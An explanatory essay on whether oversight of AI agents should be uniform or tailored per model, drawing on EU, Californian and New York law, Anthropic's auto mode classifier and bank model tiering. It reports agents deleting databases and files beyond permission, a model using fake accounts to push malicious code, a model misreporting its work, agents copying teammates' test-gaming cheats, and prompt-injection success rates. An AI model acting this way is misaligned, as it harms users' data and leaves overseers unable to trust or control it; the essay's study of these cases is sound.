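# Should oversight rules for AI agents be uniform or tailored to each model?

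## What does it mean to oversee AI agents uniformly or model by model?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with limited human direction. People oversee agents to keep those actions from causing harm. They test models, grant or refuse permissions, watch agents at work and investigate when something goes wrong. A company or government can apply the same oversight to every model, or it can practise differential monitoring, which means watching some models more closely than others, usually because of their past behaviour.

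Suppose a company runs its agents on three models, each from a different developer, and an agent running on one of them deletes a folder of customer files without permission. Under model-by-model oversight, the company could require a person's approval for deletions by agents on that model only. Under uniform oversight, it would require approval for deletions by agents on all three. Checking one model takes less staff time and puts the check where the problem occurred. Checking all three takes more time, but it also covers the next accident if a model with a clean record causes it.

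Many companies could face this choice. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and found that nine let the user pick among models from several providers. Data deletions have also involved models from more than one developer. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. By July, several developers were reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke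 something'* that Anthropic's Claude Code had removed 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds. A manager who always singled out the model most recently in the news would have changed targets twice between April and September. But readers can't tell from news reports which model is worse, because the reports leave out how much work each one was doing.

### What exactly the company would single out

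Staufer and colleagues set four conditions for counting a system as an agent. It had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input and pursue a high-level goal, in practice by making at least three tool calls on its own. It also had to have write access to a computer, so that it could change things, and cope with under-specified instructions on new tasks. A model alone cannot meet all four conditions, because write access comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh make a similar distinction. The model makes an agent flexible, and an "action layer" of tools and outside services extends what it can do, so whoever checks the agent has to check both.

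A model version is one specific trained release of a model. A new version may behave differently even if its name is similar or unchanged. In August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding product, Codex, kept using the July release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the document for the August release, distinguishes the two by month. A harness can also swap models in the middle of a job. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer who lost the directory after Anthropic's harness had automatically moved the work to another version, Opus 4.8. An incident report that blamed only "Claude" would omit the switch.

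The developer is the entity that creates the model, which is also how *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) uses the word. Other firms may alter the model afterwards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that these downstream developers can add risk by improving a model's capabilities or compromising its safety features. In the PocketOS accident, Anthropic made the model, a company called Cursor supplied the harness, and PocketOS was the business that lost its data.

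OpenAI's explanation of the July deletions shows how much this can matter. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that the company had investigated a handful of reports and found a common pattern. The user had switched on full access and was running Codex without automatic review or a sandbox, a sealed-off area that keeps an agent's mistakes away from other files. The model tried to define a temporary directory by changing HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The model made the error, but the loss also depended on the permissions the user had granted. Sottiaux works for the developer and had some reason to stress the users' settings, but the mechanism is specific enough for outsiders to test. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows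 junctions* gives a similarly mundane explanation for the loss of the 48,000 files. Junctions are links that make one folder appear inside another.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the model is the wrong thing to attach rules to, partly because future models may keep learning after release. If they do, there will be no fixed version for a record to describe.

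### Where oversight acts

Oversight can start as early as testing before release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the openings of real internal coding sessions in a simulated environment. An automated monitor graded the last step from 0 to 4 for severity. Level 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rates stayed low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) advised users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks. In one internal case, a user authorised the agent to delete three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running there and may have destroyed unsaved work.

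Test results can also stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed on deception and on asking for authorisation, according to press coverage summarised in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026).

Once an agent is in use, the harness can ask for permission before individual actions. Staufer and colleagues found that some command-line agents ask for confirmation before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents ask only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. People or software can also monitor an agent while it works. Afterwards, people can report incidents and near misses, and auditors can reconstruct what the agent did.

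In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) propose reserving "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and "oversight" for governance and review afterwards. They complain that regulators use the two words interchangeably. A broad sense of "oversight" that covers both is more useful for deciding which models get more checks, because that choice arises at each of these stages. A company might run identical tests on all three of its models and then require approvals for only one.

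Oversight has to be selective, because people cannot check everything agents do. Passi and Singh note that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action.

### Four grounds for treating agents differently

The least controversial basis for varying oversight is an agent's task and the access that comes with it. An agent that can erase a live database needs tighter permissions than one that drafts emails, whichever model it runs on.

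Oversight can also be tailored to a model's capabilities. OpenAI adapted the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models to what each could do. Sol, the flagship, and Terra, a cheaper but capable model, run with added classifiers that check for dangerous content in sensitive fields and can interrupt an answer. The reasoning is that a model that can find software vulnerabilities could do more damage than one that cannot, even if neither has ever misbehaved.

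A rule can also depend on who made the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that US law impose duties on a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing passes some level. They argue that thresholds based on a model's properties go out of date, and give the example of a vetoed California bill that would have covered models above a certain amount of training computation. The bill would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that was strong at coding. A company that distrusted one developer could use the same kind of rule for a different purpose, checking all of that developer's models because one of them had caused trouble.

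That leaves the track record, meaning the documented behaviour of a model version in tests and in use, including incidents and near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four ways for lawmakers to draw thresholds, among them the cost of developing a model, its benchmark performance and its number of commercial users. Unlike these measures, a track record exists only to the extent that somebody was already checking the model's behaviour.

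A uniform rule applies the same checks to every model doing the same task with the same access. A rule that requires approval for every deletion on a live system is uniform, even if it is much stricter than the rule for drafting emails. Under a tailored rule, the amount of checking depends on which model is acting. Rules based on capability are tailored too, but the disagreement over them is largely about measurement, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection shows. The dispute between uniform and tailored oversight is mostly about developers and track records. These raise a harder problem because they require an inference, either from a company's other models to this one or from a model's past actions to its next. An order can name particular models without relying on such an inference. A US directive of June 2026 barred non-citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal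 Framework* places it among the government's reactions to new capabilities, not to misconduct.

### A general rule can still fall unequally

Now suppose the company requires extra review for any model with two serious incidents. This rule applies to every model and names none, but it leads to extra review for some models and not others. After a few months, the checks may look the same as if the company had picked a model by name.

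Only some of that inequality would reflect real differences in risk. If one model does a hundred times as much work as another and goes wrong equally often per action, it will reach two incidents much sooner. If the company mostly runs a model with full access, small errors will become serious incidents, while the same errors inside a sandbox go unrecorded. An outside rule-maker will also have little to count when a developer publishes little, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. The rule also doesn't specify whether to count incidents by model name or by version. If the July release of GPT-5.6 Sol had one incident and the August release had another, counting by name would trigger extra review, but counting by version would not.

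Even uniform rules affect models unequally. If every deletion needs approval, the model that deletes most often will spend the most time waiting for a person. Unequal effects alone therefore do not show that a rule is unfair or badly designed. The company needs to know whether the extra burden falls on the models that are more likely to do harm.

A model's base rate is the share of its actions that are harmful. Incident counts are a poor guide to it unless somebody also counts the actions that went well. A check can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless action, as when a reviewer holds up the removal of a temporary folder, or it can let a harmful action through, which is called a miss. Stricter checks tend to reduce misses but raise more false alarms. OpenAI accepted this tradeoff with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity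 as earlier ones but also get in the way of some legitimate users. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The short case for each side

The argument for tailoring starts with reviewers' limited time. If one model version has a higher base rate of harmful actions than another on the same work, an hour spent reviewing it will catch more harm. Developers can sometimes predict the difference. OpenAI predicted from a simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5, and then found increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't directly measure safety among outside customers, who use the model differently. But they are still evidence about a particular version, gathered on comparable work, and a company should not ignore them.

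Defenders of uniform rules can accept that models differ but argue that a model's bad record may reflect its harness, permissions and amount of use as well as the model itself, and may describe a version the developer is about to replace. They can add that light checking carries its own risk. Passi and Singh observe that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and stop noticing failures. In the three-model company, that risk applies to the two models nobody has complained about, and either would do just as much harm by deleting a database.

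The choice therefore depends largely on how consistent a model's behaviour is when the harness, access and task change, and on whether that behaviour persists after the next update. The company could start by examining its own accident. If the agent that deleted the customer files had full access and no sandbox, and the other two agents do too, then requiring approval for only one model leaves the other two with the same weakness.

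## What do current laws and products do?

Current AI laws contain little about treating a model differently because of its recent behaviour. The EU and three US states have tailored rules, but these sort models mainly by capability and developers mainly by size. Where past behaviour does matter, the developer usually has to repeat an assessment. Among products, Anthropic limits one feature of its coding agent to certain models. In banking, British firms rank their models by how much depends on them.

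### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU market. Under Article 51 of the Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model falls into this class if technical evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps, is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

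The ground is capability, and the amount of computation merely stands in for it. A model can enter the class without ever having misbehaved.

The EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 with an evaluation unit of 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit that small can't examine tens of models equally closely, so officials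 will have to decide which to examine first, even if the law treats them all alike.

### How a model earns lighter checks in the EU

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. An appendix to that chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets a developer skip some checks on a model that is close enough to one with an acceptable assessment.

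A developer that has assessed a large model and wants to release a smaller, cheaper one can use the large model as a "safe reference model" for a particular systemic risk, such as cyberattacks. To do so, it must have completed the full risk assessment for the large model, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It must also know enough about the large model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable. Models already on the market when the chapter came out don't need the full assessment, so a developer may compare a new model with an old one that never went through it.

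The smaller model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it passes three tests:

- After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the smaller model could cause this kind of harm.
- The smaller model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, give or take a negligible error. The developer may ignore small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
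- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, access or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

The status applies to one risk at a time, so the smaller model could qualify for the risk of cyberattacks but not for that of biological weapons, perhaps because its training data included more biology. The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and justify its conclusion in its report to the AI Office.

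The benchmark test makes sense for these risks, since a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to a hacker. But it would be a poor guide to accidents like the deleted customer files, because a weaker model may do less damage when somebody misuses it and still make more mistakes when tidying a folder. The test for known differences does cover a model's tendencies, but a developer that has tested them lightly will know of few differences.

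The developer of a qualifying model does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model after release. It also does not have to publish a summary of the model's safety report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer is also exempt from the six-monthly report updates required for its most capable models. It must still run its own evaluations, send the AI Office a report and report serious incidents. Most of these exemptions reduce scrutiny from outside the company, so the public will know less about a qualifying model than about the model it resembles.

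The reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped for the smaller model. A model could be out of date before those missing checks fall due. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A separate duty can work faster. If a serious incident or near miss undermines the case for accepting a model's risks, the developer should update the model's report within "a reasonable amount of time". Incidents involving a similar model also count.

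Appendix 2 thus combines capability with an inference from one model to another. Elsewhere in the chapter, Samwald and colleagues also use the other grounds. Developers should widen or deepen their assessment in response to monitoring results and serious incidents, which tailors it to the model's track record. New tools can require an updated report because they change what the model can access. Small and medium-sized companies may write less detailed reports, a rule based on the developer. A second capability rule exempts a model from all of the chapter's protections against theft if a more capable model is already free to download.

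### Two thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its computation threshold at ten times the EU's. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a short transparency report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

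If a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must summarise its risk assessments for each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same two thresholds as California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature replaced a definition of large developer based on computation with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some duties are stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers pay for the office that administers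 the law and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the only one of the three that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

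California and New York use computation as a proxy for a model's capability and revenue as a measure of the developer's size. Revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in the statute that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks later. For now, a start-up and a large company could train equally powerful models and have to disclose different amounts of information to the state.

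Large developers all have the same duties, regardless of how their models have behaved. New York's penalty comes closest to a rule based on track record, since it can rise to $3 million after a first violation. But the increase depends on the developer breaking the law, and a model can behave badly without its developer having broken any law.

These laws will also produce little evidence about ordinary accidents. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, and the statutes define a catastrophe as one event that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. The loss of PocketOS's database would fall far short of these thresholds. California will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on incidents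 each year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. A company choosing among three models could not use those reports to compare them. New York's law also doesn't govern how the company supervises its agents, because it excludes firms that only use or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

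Some of this may change soon. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. In September 2026, the governor also asked state agencies for advice on mandatory independent verification and broader incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

### Should rules attach to companies instead of models?

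Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on spending to one based on computation. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open which duties these developers should have.

Part of their case is that training computation has become harder to count. Developers once spent about 99 percent of it on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to grow. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count a failed training run that the developer restarted, or the computation used to produce artificial training data. California and New York both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither state's definition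 mentions artificial data. Two states could set the same computation threshold and still disagree about whether a given model meets it.

They also argue that some dangers aren't tied to any single model. A rival might steal a secret algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each falls below the threshold. This last example matters for agents because developers increasingly run them in groups.

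Ball and Ramakrishnan look to financial regulation for a precedent. US regulators approve medicines product by product, and a medicine normally stays the same after it leaves the factory. Banks and insurers, by contrast, face many rules as institutions, because a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. Companies also change more slowly than their models do, which makes it easier for legislators to keep up.

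One of their objections applies directly to track records. If a law covered models that show a dangerous property, such as a robust tendency to deceive, developers would have a reason not to look for that property, or not to disclose it. The public depends on developers for much of what it knows about such properties. A rule that adds checks after a developer reports misbehaviour creates the same incentive. The problem is smaller when someone other than the developer gathers the evidence, as the company with three models could do by keeping its own logs.

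Defenders of computation thresholds had answered some of this before the proposal appeared. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in late 2024, treats the threshold as a first filter. Regulators would require tests of every model above it and impose restrictions only if the tests found dangerous capabilities. Without a filter, the article argues, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which start-ups could not afford. If a model like o1 gains ability from extra computation after pretraining or during use, lawmakers can count that computation too, or add a clause for models of similar capability, which the article admits is "a bit of a fudge".

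This is a good reply to anyone who wants no threshold, but it is weaker against a company-level threshold, which also exempts start-ups and which regulators can apply before a model comes out. However, if a firm spent $900 million in a year and planned to spend no more the next, it could train a very powerful model without being covered by a company threshold. A computation threshold might cover it. The two thresholds would probably cover many of the same firms now, since computation and cost rise together and, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, only five to ten US firms work at the frontier. California's compromise is reasonable. Its law uses computation to determine which developers are covered, and many of the duties it gives them concern how the company manages risk.

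Regulating companies would impose the same duties on a developer's most careful model and on the version that deletes files. Such rules suit risks that come from a company's security or testing, but they would not identify which agents need closer watching. They give a customer no reason to require approvals for one of that developer's models and not another.

### Which models can work without asking

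Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before every file change or command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier (an automated check) reviews each action before it runs. The agent proceeds if the classifier labels the action safe; otherwise the action is blocked and the agent has to try something else. The classifier can mistakenly allow unsafe actions or block safe ones. At launch, auto mode worked with only two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

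The feature began as a research preview for customers on Anthropic's Team plan. According to Anthropic's later documentation, it is now available to all users, including those who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. But it still works only with supported models, which are listed in a separate set of requirements.

This is a tailored rule in the strict sense, because whether software may replace a person's approval depends on the model version. The launch announcement gives no reason for picking those two models. Anthropic may have judged them capable enough to find a safe alternative after a block, or it may have tested the classifier with them first. Without a stated reason, customers can't tell whether a model that was left out failed a test or hasn't been tested yet.

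Under the two-incident rule in the earlier example, a new model begins with light checks and can lose them, whereas under Anthropic's list of approved models, a model gets no access to auto mode until the company adds it. The list protects users from a new version with no record. But someone who is tired of approving every command and whose model is not on the list might choose a riskier Claude Code setting that skips permission checks altogether, which Anthropic warns against using outside isolated environments.

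OpenAI also applies extra classifiers to two named models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These classifiers add an automated check, whereas Anthropic lets certain models go without a human check.

Once auto mode is running, the rules depend on the action and its target. The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own environment, unless a more specific rule or instruction permits them. The agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user directly tells it to, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". Some actions are prohibited whatever the user asks for. Companies can also require a person to approve particular commands, and the software applies that requirement before the command reaches the classifier. The company with three models could likewise use its own harness to require approval for deletions by any of them.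 So Anthropic uses the model version to decide who gets auto mode, and then task and access to decide what the agent may do in that mode.

### How British banks rank their models

Banks have had to decide how closely to check thousands of models, such as formulas that estimate whether a borrower will repay. In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority set out principles for this in supervisory statement SS1/23. Under these principles, a bank gives each model a tier based on its materiality and complexity, and uses the tiers to decide which models get priority for independent validation and other controls.

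Materiality includes the money at stake, the number of customers affected and how much a business decision depends on the model. Complexity covers the model's data and methods, and can include how hard its results are to explain. For an AI agent, materiality roughly corresponds to the agent's task and access. Complexity is a property of the model, but it concerns how easily people can understand and check the model rather than how capable it is.

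A bank using this scheme would give the three agents the same materiality rating if they did the same job and could delete the same files. Any difference in tier would have to come from complexity. Banks must also monitor how their models perform, and can restrict the use of one that performs badly, so the deleted folder would matter there.

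## Does a model's record predict what it will do next?

A track record is most useful when the same model version keeps doing the same kind of work with the same tools. It can mislead after an update, in a different harness or when the agent works alongside other agents. Serious incidents are so rare that most companies will see too few to tell which of two models is safer.

### Models differ on the same test

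One fairly well-controlled comparison tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will follow them. The firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 such attacks, ten times each, on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a classifier reviews each action. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review, a comparable mode of Codex, 42 of 720 succeeded (5.83 percent). Outside a test, a successful attack could have led to stolen data or financial fraud.

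Anthropic paid for this test of its own product against a competitor's, but some features of the design make the result more believable. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and gave both agents the same browser tools. The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which probably made them more dangerous to other Claude models than to OpenAI's. However, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83 percent figure applies to an older version.

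Trajectory Labs also ran the agents in modes without these automated reviews. Attacks then succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09 percent, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. A gap that large suggests the models themselves differ in how easily they are fooled, although Claude Code and Codex also differ in other ways.

An Anthropic model did worst on another kind of misbehaviour. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported 19 unsanctioned actions in total, most by Mythos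 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those counts leave out how many runs each model had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards.

AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation and compared models from several developers. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the problems were "particularly prominent in Mythos 5" but that other developers' models had similar ones. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's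 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A company would therefore have good reason to be more careful with Mythos 5 in security work, but much less reason to distrust every Anthropic model or to assume that a model resistant to prompt injection will also stay within its instructions.

### An update can make a model better or worse

Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested it in simulated hacking exercises, with its cyber classifiers turned off to see what it would attempt if nothing blocked it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. But according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's own evaluations found the new model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions and stay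 within its authorised scope.

Both results could be right, because AISI looked at hacking exercises, and a model could become more reckless there while becoming more careful elsewhere. A customer deciding whether to relax its checks after the update would have to judge which test was more like its own work.

The next version, the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, also got worse on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had meant it for ChatGPT and Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But in Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and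 sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Anyone who had judged GPT-6.1 Astra by GPT-6 Astra's record would have been too optimistic, and judging GPT-6.2 Astra by GPT-6.1 Astra, the version that failed, could be too pessimistic. The release implies that OpenAI thought GPT-6.2 Astra was good enough, but a customer's own tests of the new version would be stronger evidence.

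Dishonesty of the kind Jain described also makes the record incomplete. If an agent misreports what it did and the company relies on the agent's summaries, some incidents will never be recorded. The company would need logs from the harness to find them.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour is a better precedent for prediction because OpenAI based it on tests of the new version on realistic work, rather than assuming it would behave like the old one.

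### The harness changes the result too

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to results from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. These scores measure ability, though, so they don't show that the model would be safer in one setup than in another.

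In the prompt-injection test, moving GPT-5.6 Sol from Codex's Full Access mode to Auto-review cut the share of successful attacks from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. A log entry that recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would therefore mix two quite different levels of risk. But GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review still did worse than the Claude models did without it, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of mode in this test.

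The company with three models could avoid much of this problem by testing all three in its own harness, with the permissions they will have in deployment, and comparing the results directly. A record from someone else's harness would be a reason to run this test, but it would not be a good substitute for it.

### How other agents affect a model

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how this affects cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test, which every correct program would fail. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that cheated made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned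 the wrong answer the test expected.

Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and labelled it accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33 percent cheated even though the file was empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty file but not the sentence.

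Once an agent could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it nearly always cheated as well. The rate was 94 percent, compared with 4 percent for agents who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in view and used three OpenAI models, with 78 agents in each condition:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
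| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-4.1 had the best record of the three models when no cheat was in view, though its lead over GPT-5.6 Terra (9 against 17 percent) is small enough to be chance. When a cheat was in view, GPT-4.1 cheated far more often than Terra (86 against 58 percent), and that difference is too large to be chance. A company that compared the two only on work with no cheat in view would have had no reason to watch GPT-4.1 more closely, and might have watched Terra instead.

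Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Unlike the other differences between models, this one persisted when the surroundings changed. But Anthropic's other models may not behave the same way. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

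Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat copied it. They could still see a method in the rejected code that passed the tests. Warnings from honest agents helped more, especially if they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

Cheating also carried over to new work, at least within one conversation. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32 percent of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. So part of the model's apparent tendency to cheat came from the particular conversation. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those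 with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

About four-fifths of the agents were copies of Luna, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show that file deletions would spread among agents at similar rates. But they do show that a model can go from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating because of what is in a shared file, even when its weights and the rule in its instructions stay the same. If the three-model company lets its agents work in one code repository, extra checks on the model that cheated first may come too late to keep the others from cheating.

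### How much a clean record shows

If an agent has a fixed chance *p* of causing an incident in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance of *n* sessions in a row without an incident is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record is the *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

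After 10,000 sessions without an incident, the upper bound on a model's incident rate is 3 in 10,000, or one incident in 3,333 sessions. If the true rate were higher, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but the record isn't enough to establish that. A company running 1,000 sessions a day could go ten days without an incident and still face one every three or four days on average.

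For an agent that can delete a production database, a company might want the bound below one in 100,000. That takes 300,000 clean sessions, or 300 days at 1,000 sessions a day. Few versions stay in use that long before a newer one replaces them. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Sol in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

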